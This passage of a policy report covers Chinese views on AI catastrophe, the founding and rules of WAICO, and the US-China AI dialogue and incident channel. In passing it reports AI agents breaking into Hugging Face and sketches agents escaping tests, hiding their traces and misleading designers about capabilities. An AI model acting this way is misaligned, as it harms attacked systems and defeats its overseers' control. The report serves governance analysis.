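The article's political weight is also in dispute. Jacquesthibs notes that some may see it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that it does not call for slowing down. Other articles in the party's press in 2026 are also a reason not to treat this one as the official line. In May *Qiushi* printed a piece by Yu Xiaohui, head of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, that presented AI as a strategic contest. In June Yang Jianlei wrote in *Hongqi Wengao*,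 a sister journal, that AI is a tool of production and not another kind of mind, and that panic about machines replacing people could lead to strategic misjudgements.

By late July, after AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, the tone on *Qiushi*'s website had changed. Zhong Yan, a commentator there, compared the agents to a student who climbs out of an exam and searches the teacher's desk for the answers. Zhong wrote that more and more people see loss of control as a real risk rather than science fiction. But Zhong said refusing to develop AI was not an option, and blamed the break-in on America's market-led approach. Zhong evidently took the danger seriously, but also used it to argue for faster governance, continued development and less American influence.

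### Scientists and their red lines

Three of the scientists who lead CnAISDA, China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes, have spoken publicly about advanced AI. One of them, the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, said in June 2025 that once large models become intelligent enough, "they will deceive people", and called for attention to existential risks.

Zeng Yi, who has long argued for slower development, has given the bluntest warnings. He told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI could cause human extinction in both the short and long term. At the World Peace Forum in Beijing in July 2026, according to Sina, he said this risk had always existed and people must not forget their responsibility to control AI. On the panel with Senator Sanders in April, he said there was no practical way to make superintelligence safe enough to rule out a catastrophe.

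Xue Lan, who advises the State Council, is more concerned with institutions. On the same panel he called existing AI agreements "fragmented and not as effective as they should be". MIRI says all three men have expressed concern that superhuman AI could be deadly, but the remark it quotes from Xue doesn't show this. His views may still matter more for policy than Zeng's, because he is closer to the government.

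Chinese academics who write about superintelligence may also use "existential" to mean something other than a threat of extinction. In *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) say that superintelligence is becoming a real-world problem and describe its risks as existential. They mean chiefly that it could change how people exist and relate to machines. They propose a set of "intelligent contracts" between humans and AI, with people deciding disputes.

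Chinese and Western scientists have agreed on more precise language in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of private meetings that began in 2023. Yao, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, a British computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, are among the participants. At their meeting in Beijing in March 2024 they set out five red lines:

- No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help.
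- None should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- None should substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction.
- None should carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- None should consistently mislead its designers or regulators about its ability or likelihood to cross the other lines.

The other red lines depend on the last one, because a test is of little use if the model can hide its capabilities. At later meetings in Venice (2024) and Shanghai (2025), the scientists discussed emergency preparedness and how to make red lines verifiable. These statements show that experts from both countries can agree on what to forbid, but the statements do not bind any government.

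The wording would also need to be more precise before a regulator could use it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face carried out a cyberattack on their own, but whether they crossed the fourth line depends on which losses count as serious. The first line depends on what counts as human approval, since an engineer might approve every change to a model or only the start of a process that then runs for months.

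### What company leaders expect

Of the red lines, China's companies are approaching the first most openly. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, told employees in July 2026 that the company would spend the next two years on AI systems that can improve themselves. Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai abroad, later said it would spend about 60% of the net proceeds of a $5 billion fundraising on its next models and a "fully self-training system", according to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*.

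Tang has described an early version of recursive self-improvement. In September, an agent running on Zhipu's GLM-5.3 did most of the work of getting another of the company's models, GLM-5.3-Flash, to run on Chinese-made chips. This took two weeks and raised the model's throughput 3.2-fold, Yicai reported. Engineers had built layers of checks that let the agent verify its own work. Each task an agent completes can also help train its successor. Tang said that full recursive self-improvement was still far off, but that the process had begun.

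Li (2026) reports in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* that in November he called recursive self-improvement a critical path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work, and said it would create new risks for human oversight. Mint reported that he had also promised to invest in "extreme safety governance", including billions of dollars for research into how AI makes decisions. That is a very large promise for a company of Zhipu's size, and actual spending would be better evidence of his commitment.

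Researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory and other institutions published a five-stage road map to recursive self-improvement in September. In the first stage, an AI only carries out improvement procedures that engineers have designed. It then starts to choose how to upgrade itself, and later decides what new information or experience it needs. In the last stage, it keeps refining the methods by which AI improves. An improvement counts only if it lasts beyond a single task and successor systems inherit it. The researchers give no timetable. They want developers to verify each update in a test environment before using it.

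Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, who used to work at OpenAI, has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". He seems mainly interested in useful products. In June he said that AI now has a general method for solving problems and that the harder part is finding good ones, according to Sinica's *In the Second Half of Tencent’s AI Journey* (2026).

Jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies believe in AGI but not, or not yet, in superintelligence. The companies are open about pursuing AGI. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) describes a January summit called AGI-Next, held by Zhipu and Tsinghua, where leading figures from Moonshot, Alibaba's Qwen team and Tencent spoke. If these leaders expect AI to level off near human ability, they would see self-improvement mainly as a way to save labour and computing power. But the view that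 they don't believe in superintelligence is one observer's impression, and company heads may not tell investors or regulators everything they expect.

Some engineers at leading Chinese laboratories told the *Wall Street Journal* that an existential threat seemed distant because their models still trailed American ones. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab suggested that people at American laboratories may simply see more dangerous behaviour. If she is right, Chinese engineers should become more worried as their models improve.

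### Two readings of the record

MIRI concludes from its survey that China has signalled a willingness to engage on AI governance since at least 2017. The survey includes vice-premier Ding Xuexiang, who warned at Davos in January 2025 that "reckless competition among countries" would lead to a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that everyone ignores. In 2023 China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, said that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". Officials have repeated such statements for years, so the statements are hard to dismiss as a reaction to one news story.

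MIRI predictably found promising signals because it set out to collect them. It quotes Xi on human control but leaves out his criticism of countries that put their own security first. Many of its quotations come from speeches to foreign audiences, and the officials it quotes call for frameworks and coordination far more often than for limits.

MIRI's July edition said Xi had "warned that AI could escape human control". The October edition drops those words and gives only the quotation. The new version is more careful, because Xi did not say how likely he thought loss of control was, although his call for measures against it implies that it could happen.

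The other reading is that Beijing sees AI as powerful but governable and objects to slowing down. This fits Chen's essay, Guo's statement, Yang's description of AI as a tool, and the government's response to Anthropic's Mythos. According to Mint, Beijing reacted to Mythos with alarm and pushed Chinese companies to match it. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment told CBS News that China's government regards calls for a slower pace as an American effort "to assert its technological dominance".

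This reading does not easily explain the November *Qiushi* article or Framework 3.0's warning about self-improving AI. It also relies heavily on China's refusal to slow down, but a government that feared a catastrophe might still reject a pause that kept it in second place.

For now, the second reading fits the officials better, and the first fits Yao and Zeng. Both readings are consistent with China joining talks, sharing warnings and calling for human control, so more of these actions would not show which is right. The evidence that could show this involves China giving something up.

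| Future event | If leaders fear a catastrophe | If they think AI is governable |
|---|---|---|
| A new central policy document on AI | It repeats the warning about human survival and gives a ministry the job of acting on it | It keeps to "safe, reliable and controllable" |
| A company builds a self-training system | Regulators require reports and human approval, even before release | Regulators leave internal research alone or help to fund it |
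| A Chinese model escapes during an internal test | The government halts similar work and warns other countries | The company fixes the fault and continues |
| Chinese models catch up with American ones | Officials become more willing to discuss limits | Officials continue to reject them |
| The United States offers equal limits that both sides can check | China bargains over the terms | China refuses whatever the terms |

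The result of any one test could mislead. China might keep an AI's escape secret out of embarrassment, or reject equal limits because it distrusted the inspectors. Offering equal limits would still be the most informative test, because it removes the objection that a slowdown would lock in an American lead. Beijing's rejection of Amodei's proposal in September did not test this, because he wanted the United States to keep its chip controls while development slowed.

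## The World AI Cooperation Organization

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) shows that China can found an international body on AI that other states will join. Its founding agreement gives it broad scope to help poorer countries obtain and use AI, and some scope to coordinate rules and technical standards. But WAICO has no stated power to inspect developers or punish states.

### From the 2023 initiative to the signing in Shanghai

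Xi Jinping proposed a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. In *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, traces WAICO to two of the initiative's principles: respect for each country's sovereignty over how it deploys AI, and the development of AI as a global public good under the UN framework. The initiative also supported talks at the UN about an international institution to govern AI.

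The *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office, 2024), adopted at a conference in Shanghai in July 2024, called for international cooperation to keep AI safe, reliable, controllable and fair. On 26 July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed creating the World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with its headquarters in Shanghai. The conference at which he spoke drew participants from 73 countries and regions, according to Fudan University.

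The same conference released an action plan, which Digital Watch's *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reproduces. The plan described AI as an international public good, but also called for countries to share information about threats and for a system to test AI for risks.

China then looked for members. Xi promoted the organisation at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in South Korea in November 2025, and the government was still inviting countries to join in June 2026, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). No country had formally announced that it would join before the signing on 16 July 2026, according to *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026). Twenty-nine countries did so that day, ten days short of a year after Li's proposal.

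The organisation's priorities have changed since 2025, when Ma Zhaoxu, a senior Chinese diplomat, said it would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. By November 2026, the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun was emphasising practical cooperation and support for the Global South, according to *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* by the blogger Mchunu (2026). Governments can agree on training courses more easily than on rules, which may help explain why so many signed so quickly.

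### How the organisation works

The founding agreement is public, and Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, has analysed it article by article. Article 2 sets out four purposes: making human-centred AI available to all, creating fair conditions for its development, closing the gap in access between countries, and addressing AI's risks together. Article 3 limits WAICO to civilian AI. The understanding that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen on military decisions is therefore outside its remit, although hospitals and armies may use the same model to write code.

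SESEC groups WAICO's work into three areas. The first is building members' ability to use AI through training, joint research and policy exchanges. The second is matching members that need a technology with those that can supply it. The third is supporting the UN's work on AI. The agreement also allows WAICO to coordinate members' AI strategies, governance rules and technical standards.

A Council of all member states makes the decisions, and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council meets in plenary session at least once a year and elects a chairperson, taking geographical balance into account. It can create working groups and other subsidiary bodies, and give observer status to non-member states and intergovernmental organisations. An American or European government could therefore observe the work without joining. The agreement does not define the chairperson's powers, so they will probably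 depend on the Council's rules of procedure.

At least two-thirds of the members must be present for a decision, and they must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, a proposal needs the support of two-thirds of the members present and voting. With 29 members, the quorum is 20, and 14 of those 20 could carry a vote. (Magliveras says 13, but that is only 65%.) With 38 members, the quorum is 26, and 18 votes could be enough. If all 38 attended and voted, 26 would have to vote in favour, so any 13 could block a proposal. China has no veto, and its vote has the same weight as any other member's.

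The WAICO agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. Magliveras warns that with three members, two would make a quorum and one could carry a decision. That would happen only if the other member present abstained and abstentions didn't count as votes, but three members would still be strangely few to govern a global technology.

EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported on 10 November that China was the first of the founding members, by then 38, to approve the agreement. Russia's government accepted it about a week later and told its foreign ministry to notify China, according to the Russian news service Vesti. China is the depositary, the government that keeps the treaty and records who has joined. Klerk.ru, a Russian business site, says the agreement takes effect on 26 November, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree,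 so it has probably confused the two. It is unclear whether a third state had ratified by early December.

Member states will pay annual contributions on a scale based on that of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail, which has ten classes and an extra one for the least developed countries. The Council can also consider each state's economic development and ability to pay. WAICO may earn money from cooperative projects and, if the Council agrees, accept money from other governments, companies and individuals. The agreement forbids contributions that would distort the organisation's purposes. Members would have to apply this rule carefully if an AI developer offered to pay for work on safety standards that its own models had to meet.

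Any state may apply to join, and the Council decides on each application. A member can leave by giving at least a year's notice but must still pay what it owes.

Caixin Global (2026) reports that WAICO follows the purposes of the UN Charter but sits outside the UN system. WAICO has no authority to write UN rules, but its functions include promoting "convergence" with UN work on AI. Magliveras suggests that WAICO could take part in UN discussions as an organisation and that any rules it produced could shape a later UN agreement. The UN has a scientific panel and a government dialogue on AI, but it is not negotiating a treaty.

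### Who joined and who stayed out

The founding signatories came mostly from Asia and Africa. Eight more states signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The table uses SESEC's regional list of the 37 signatories, which places Russia in Asia. EconoTimes gives the total as 38 but does not name the additional country.

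| Region | Signed on 16 July | Signed on 30–31 July |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | China, Indonesia, Pakistan, Russia, Myanmar, Uzbekistan, Malaysia, Kazakhstan, Cambodia, Tajikistan, Laos, Kyrgyzstan, Oman | Vietnam, Iran, Brunei |
| Africa | Ethiopia, South Africa, Kenya, Algeria, Mozambique, Cameroon, Zambia, Senegal, Congo (Brazzaville), Lesotho | Tanzania, Sudan, Togo |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Venezuela, Cuba, Nicaragua | Dominica |
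| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

These 37 countries have roughly 40% of the world's population, or about 3.3 billion people, of whom more than two-fifths live in China. SESEC quotes a Chinese estimate of nearly half, which is too high. WAICO's members include both authoritarian states and countries that hold competitive elections, such as Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia and Kenya.

The organization's technical capability comes almost entirely from China. SESEC notes that most of the other members have limited technological capabilities, and none of them has a company that competes with OpenAI, Anthropic or the leading Chinese developers. These members have good reason to want AI to be safe, but little direct influence over the companies that could build dangerous systems.

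Several large developing countries are missing from the list of 37, including India, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates. All three belong to BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes China. India and the UAE signed the American-led declaration on AI supply chains in November. Seven of the eleven members of ASEAN, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, have signed WAICO's agreement, but Singapore, which has a prominent role in AI safety research, has not.

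Attending the Shanghai conference was not a commitment to join. Official representatives came from 102 countries and international organisations, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). Thailand's prime minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, spoke there about using AI against cyber fraud and human trafficking, but Thailand is not on SESEC's list.

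Governments have several possible reasons for not joining WAICO. President Trump rejects global regulation of AI, which makes American membership unlikely whatever the terms. Magliveras thinks the EU will not be interested because it already has the AI Act. But a domestic law does not prevent a government from joining an international body, and China has invited the European Commission to join WAICO. A country may also be waiting to see what WAICO does or what it costs.

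### Training places and regional centres

Xi announced the first practical offers at the conference. China will provide 5,000 places in AI training courses and seminars for developing countries over five years. It also plans to set up cooperation centres with ASEAN, the African Union, the Arab League and three other groupings, and will provide its Mazu weather-warning system to 30 countries.

The training programme is small for the number of people it is meant to serve. It offers 1,000 places a year, or fewer than eight for each of more than 130 developing countries. If only the other 37 founding members used it, each would get about 27 places a year. That could help to staff a small regulator, but it would do little to train a country's engineers. The effect also depends on whether the courses teach officials to test models for dangerous abilities or to install them.

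The Chinese government could have made these offers without founding WAICO. Veronika Blablová of the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS) makes a similar point in its *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), describing WAICO as mostly a container for AI projects that China was already running with individual countries. A multilateral body could still improve these projects if its members chose them together and compared the results.

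Some members want more from WAICO than training. Caixin reports that Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, asked for better access to advanced models and computing power for developing countries. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, offered to host a regional office for Central Asia. WAICO's leadership had not been decided when SESEC described it, and in November the Chinese government was still preparing the organization for full operation.

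### What it could do for safety

WAICO can help members agree on standards. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a grouping of post-Soviet communications authorities, lists harmonising technical standards and making systems work together among WAICO's main functions. But many technical standards have little to do with catastrophic risk. One standard might let a Kenyan hospital connect its records to a Chinese model, while another might require a developer to test whether the model helps people make a pathogen. The agreement allows work on both kinds without giving priority to either.

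Magliveras believes WAICO could produce legally binding principles and guidelines without a new treaty. This would require an article in the agreement obliging members to follow the Council's decisions, and he does not cite one. China would also be asking others to accept more than it requires at home, where its guidance on loss of control is mostly voluntary.

The Council could set up a working group for testing, although testing is not one of the functions that Magliveras lists. For example, experts from several member states could agree on a test of whether a model can break into hospital computers. They could run it on an open-weight model such as Kimi K3 without asking Moonshot's permission, then publish a warning if the model succeeded. Members could use that warning when deciding whether their hospitals should adopt the model.

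A test like this would come too late to stop the model from spreading. The working group would need the developer's cooperation or a government order to examine a model before release, or one that a company uses only internally. It would also need independent experts, because if Chinese institutions designed the test, ran it and interpreted the results, the project would be multilateral mainly in name.

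Blablová thinks WAICO could make AI safer by pushing Chinese developers to test their models more rigorously. She says studies have found some leading Chinese models easier to "jailbreak" than comparable Western ones, meaning users can get around their refusals more easily. More rigorous testing would help even if the United States never joined WAICO, since many countries use the Chinese models.

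WAICO has no inspectors, and Magliveras's account mentions no penalty for a state that ignores its standards. An article on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, proposes an organisation of the same name with powers that the one founded in Shanghai lacks. The proposed organisation could monitor compliance and prevent the concentration of AI capabilities from threatening global stability.

WAICO's membership makes it hard to add strict rules on frontier models. Such rules would apply almost entirely to Chinese companies, since the other members have no comparable developers. China would then be accepting limits that its American competitors did not share. Two-thirds of the members could in theory outvote China, but they would find it difficult to enforce the rules against the country that hosts WAICO and provides much of what they want from it.

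Members could cooperate more easily on how people use models. They could share reports of failures and attacks, agree on labels for AI-generated content, or set common safety requirements for government purchases of AI. A small country that reports a faulty medical system might protect patients elsewhere, even if it has no influence over how companies train frontier models.

### The supporters' case and the critics' case

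Supporters argue that the world has no coherent system for managing AI's risks and that China is at least trying to build one. A December 2025 editorial in *Nature* favoured engaging with China's plans. Digital Watch's *China pushes global leadership on AI governance*, written while WAICO was still a proposal, warns that separate national approaches could fragment safety standards. It suggests that an international framework similar to nuclear oversight could help governments check compliance.

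This is a reason to negotiate with China, but WAICO as founded does not meet the need. The statute that created the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957 provided for inspectors. WAICO's members would have to amend their agreement or negotiate another one to get anything comparable. Supporters can fairly reply that few states would have signed an agreement that included inspections, and that officials who work together on easier problems may later be able to negotiate harder ones.

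Guterres gave the project political support by attending the signing. He called it a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, Xinhua reported, and praised China's open models. But according to Caixin, he also went further than WAICO's present plans by asking countries to recognise one another's standards for testing models, identifying risks and assigning liability, all grounded in international law. He also said that the UN would soon propose a fund for AI development. His speech is better read as a call for China's project to serve wider rules than as approval of WAICO as the place to write them.

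*Keep an eye on China's AI governance offensive* (2026), published in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *The Strategist*, rejects the whole approach, arguing that China wants to catch up technologically and export illiberal values. It quotes Singapore law professor Henry Gao as saying that China promotes openness because it still needs foreign models, talent, chips and research. It also objects that Xi criticises others for treating AI as a security matter while China uses trade, data and rare earths for its own security.

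Every founder of an international body expects to gain something, so self-interest alone does not make China's proposal bad. China's need for foreign cooperation might let others bargain for better safety rules. The objection about values is harder to answer. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a free-expression organisation, told CEIAS that China's idea of digital sovereignty means, in practice, deferring to state control of information. He expects officials who work together in WAICO to promote Chinese approaches in more influential organisations, even if WAICO itself writes few rules.

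Chatham House is similarly cautious about the phrase "human control", which in China effectively means control by Communist Party bodies. This may not matter much for some dangers, because a tested method of shutting down an escaped AI system protects people whether the official using it works for a democracy or a dictatorship. But governments that want human control partly to protect individual freedom would have reason to reject a standard that also made it easier to censor a chatbot.

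The Strategist also cites the failure of a treaty against weapons in outer space, which China and Russia proposed in 2008 and revised in 2014 but few countries supported. WAICO has already done better, because states have signed its agreement. However, it requires much less of states, since it offers them training and technology, while the space treaty would have restricted their weapons. The comparison would become more relevant if WAICO tried to restrict AI.

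Chatham House, citing a private conversation with a Chinese official, says China plans to expand WAICO's membership greatly, mostly with countries in the Global South. More members would strengthen China's claim to speak for developing countries and give it more partners in UN debates. They would not bring WAICO much closer to governing frontier AI unless some had influence over the developers of frontier AI.

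### The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank

China has previously founded an organisation that American allies joined against Washington's wishes. Xi proposed the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) in 2013, and 21 Asian countries signed a preliminary agreement in October 2014. Britain announced in March 2015 that it would join, and Germany, France and Italy followed within days. Australia and South Korea also joined. The bank opened in January 2016 with 57 founding members, which did not include the United States or Japan.

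WAICO's early members are mostly developing countries, but the AIIB's history is a reason not to dismiss it on those grounds. The bank's first signatories were also mostly developing countries, and there were fewer of them. However, Britain moved to join the AIIB less than five months after that first signing, and WAICO has now existed for about as long without attracting any G7 member.

The AIIB also had more to offer rich countries. It planned to lend from $100 billion in capital, and members hoped their companies would win work on the roads and power stations it financed. WAICO offers training, which Germany or Australia does not need from China, and access to Chinese models that anyone can already download. Rich countries would join mainly to influence the rules or learn about Chinese safety work, and WAICO has not yet shown that it will let them do much of either.

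Countries that applied to the bank early enough could help write its articles, so European governments could argue that they would improve its standards from inside. WAICO's founding agreement is already settled, but its Council still has to adopt rules of procedure and financial regulations. The organization's first members can shape these, which gives a sympathetic but cautious country some reason to join early.

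The two organisations also allocate votes differently. Votes in the AIIB depend largely on shares in the bank, and China holds about a quarter of them, enough to block major decisions. In WAICO's Council, each member has an equal vote. This seems less favourable to China, but rich countries with strong AI companies might also dislike having the same vote as the many states without such companies. The AIIB's formal rules did not remove all doubts about China's influence. Canada suspended its dealings with the bank in 2023 after a departing Canadian executive claimed that Communist Party members controlled it, which the bank denied.

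The comparison's main weakness is that infrastructure lending is much less sensitive than frontier AI. A bank can publish its accounts and loan terms without giving away a military advantage, whereas a safety inspection could reveal how a developer trains its best model or where its computers are vulnerable. European governments could join the AIIB and keep their military alliance with the United States intact, but that would be harder with an AI organisation that asked them to share sensitive test results with China.

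## The US-China dialogue and incident channel

The United States has not joined WAICO, but it has discussed AI risk directly with China intermittently since 2023. The talks have produced a statement on nuclear weapons, a standing dialogue, an agreement to set up an incident channel, and an unwritten understanding on military AI. The governments have said very little about how the channel would work, and much of its value depends on those details.

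### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, in November 2023. The Los Angeles Times describes this as the two countries' first high-level discussion of the dangers of AI. It reports that Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about wanting an emergency line, and that the leaders authorised talks between officials.

Those talks took place in Geneva in May 2024 and went badly. Four people who attended told the newspaper that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. The Chinese foreign ministry's account at the time called the exchange deep, professional and constructive, but also recorded a stern protest against American restrictions on China's AI industry. Both accounts agree that China raised the restrictions, but they differ on whether the two sides also had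 a useful discussion of risk.

American participants have offered different explanations. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. He also thought they found loss of control abstract because Chinese companies were focused on practical uses of AI. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, doubts that China was really so uninterested in the most advanced systems. He urges the Trump administration to approach any new talks with "clear-eyed expectations". The newspaper suggests that Beijing may stress its weaker position to win concessions. All of these explanations come from Americans, and a Chinese official might say that the chip controls were more urgent.

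In Lima, Peru, that November, the two presidents still agreed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts, but neither accepted any inspection. The wording is narrower than a ban on AI in nuclear command and control, which is how people often summarise it. It would allow a military to use AI to detect incoming missiles, as long as a person decided whether to fire back.

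Sullivan said he urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the dialogue, but it showed little interest. The talks lapsed for more than a year.

### The return to talks in 2026

Anthropic's release of its Mythos model changed the administration's mind, according to the Los Angeles Times. Officials told the newspaper that the model's hacking abilities had alarmed both governments, which had quietly discussed an emergency channel before Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May. One senior official said the form of the channel was "yet to be determined". Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, saw almost no support among American policymakers for formal talks on governing AI with China.

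The summit did not settle the matter. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" as the main result. Fudan University said the meeting moved AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* is more cautious and describes the "uncertain promise" of the new consultation channels.

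Four months later, on 20 September, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in Manhattan and proposed a system of alerts for AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that Beijing had not yet said whether it would accept and that the two sides had kept chip export controls out of the discussion. The subject of chips had taken over the Geneva talks.

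China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first dialogue on AI within the two countries' trade negotiations, according to a state television report carried by Wallstreetcn. The ministry said follow-up work would also take place in those negotiations. Washington, however, said the new dialogue's first session would be in November, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

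Trump and Xi approved the dialogue and the incident channel at their Washington summit a few days later. They also agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their militaries, CBS News reported. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said the dialogue would meet by November.

Afterwards the two governments described the agreement differently. The Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun welcomed the dialogue but repeated that the United Nations should have the central role. Bessent said the talks could cover autonomous agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

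Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, told an audience there that the two countries might not be able to achieve much more than these limited results. He argued that China has little reason to accept limits because it is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up (VOA).

### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

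On 10 November Bessent spoke in New York at the 60th anniversary dinner of the National Committee on US-China Relations. He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. He hoped to exchange methods for testing models before release, and warned against illusions about the countries' differences. China's ambassador, Xie Feng, also spoke. *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (ifeng, 2026) summarizes Xie's speech as a call for cooperation in trade, technology and culture, and attributes all the specific plans for AI to Bessent.

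Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting amid new friction over chips. The US Commerce Department had tightened its chip rules three days earlier.

The main result for AI became public a day later, when Bessent described the understanding on military decisions in a television interview. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". Later, in a passage that AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes, he said that no "major military operation" should be launched without a human involved.

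The first of these commitments would cover a ship's defences firing automatically at an incoming missile. A country might satisfy the third by having a general approve the start of a campaign and letting machines choose every target after that. Both armed forces have reasons to prefer the third. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's military wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before an opponent does. In September the American secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command.

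EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism, so the account does not settle the wording. The Lima statement covers less but is more reliable, because both governments put it in writing.

Trump's remarks that week seemed to conflict. In his summit speech, he rejected "globalist" regulation of AI. But he then told a Fox News reporter that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", and on 20 November he announced that they had agreed on some "joint guardrails". *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026) quotes both remarks, along with Trump's condition that regulation must not "destroy trillions of dollars of value".

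The simplest way to reconcile these statements is to suppose that Trump objects to rules written by international bodies but will consider modest ones he negotiates with Xi himself. That would allow for the incident channel and explain his lack of interest in WAICO. But he did not say what the guardrails were, and the White House did not respond to a request from *The Epoch Times* for more detail. The phrase may refer only to the understanding Bessent described.

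### After Shenzhen

It is unclear whether the promised November session took place. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that both sides had confirmed it for 27 November, after several rounds of preparation in person and online. No other report seems to give that date. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri wrote in the Chinese outlet Caixin only that the session was due that month. Neither government appears to have published an account of it by 4 December.

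Abiri proposed that the dialogue next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. This would be a larger step than an incident channel, because it concerns what companies do before anything goes wrong.

Trump and Xi are expected to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Says He Doesn't Expect Putin To Attend Florida G20 Summit* (2026). They still have tariff issues to resolve there, so AI will compete for time. The wider summit is also unlikely to produce common rules. Patrick's *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (2026) reported in July, citing unnamed sources, that the United States had cut back the G20's agenda.

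### How an incident channel would work

If an American company's AI agent got out of a test and broke into computers in China, a warning would have to pass through several stages before it helped anyone.

First, the company has to detect the incident, which is harder than detecting an explosion because the AI agent may leave few traces or hide them. The company must then tell its government, which may learn nothing unless the law requires a report. Officials compare the report with the threshold agreed with China. If the incident meets it, they notify a named office in Beijing that has staff on duty.

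The first notice could briefly state what happened, when, which systems were affected, whether the activity has stopped, and whom to call. Technical staff on both sides would then exchange the details needed to find and repair the damage. The Chinese government would confirm receipt, describe any damage it had found and ask questions. Ideally it would also delay any retaliation while the staff checked the American account.

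If the agent exploited an unknown flaw in common software, a full report would show China how to exploit it too. Chinese rules in force since 2021 require companies to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days, which makes American firms nervous about where the information goes. China has reason to worry too, because American intelligence agencies keep some flaws secret for their own use. One solution is to tell the other side at once how to recognise and block the intrusion, but withhold details of the flaw until the software's maker has fixed it. Paul Triolo of DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA that the protection of sensitive information would largely determine whether the channel lasted.

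Only some of these parts exist.

| Part of the channel | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Mainly the developers' own monitoring | Mainly the developers' own monitoring |
| Report to the government | California requires reports of the gravest incidents; no comparable federal duty | Network operators must report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours; no equivalent duty for AI incidents as such |
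| Threshold for warning the other country | None published | None published |
| Office that sends and receives warnings | None named | None named |
| Technical staff | Federal AI testing and cybersecurity agencies could provide them | The national cyber emergency team or CnAISDA's members could provide them |
| Rules on replies and secrets | None published | None published |

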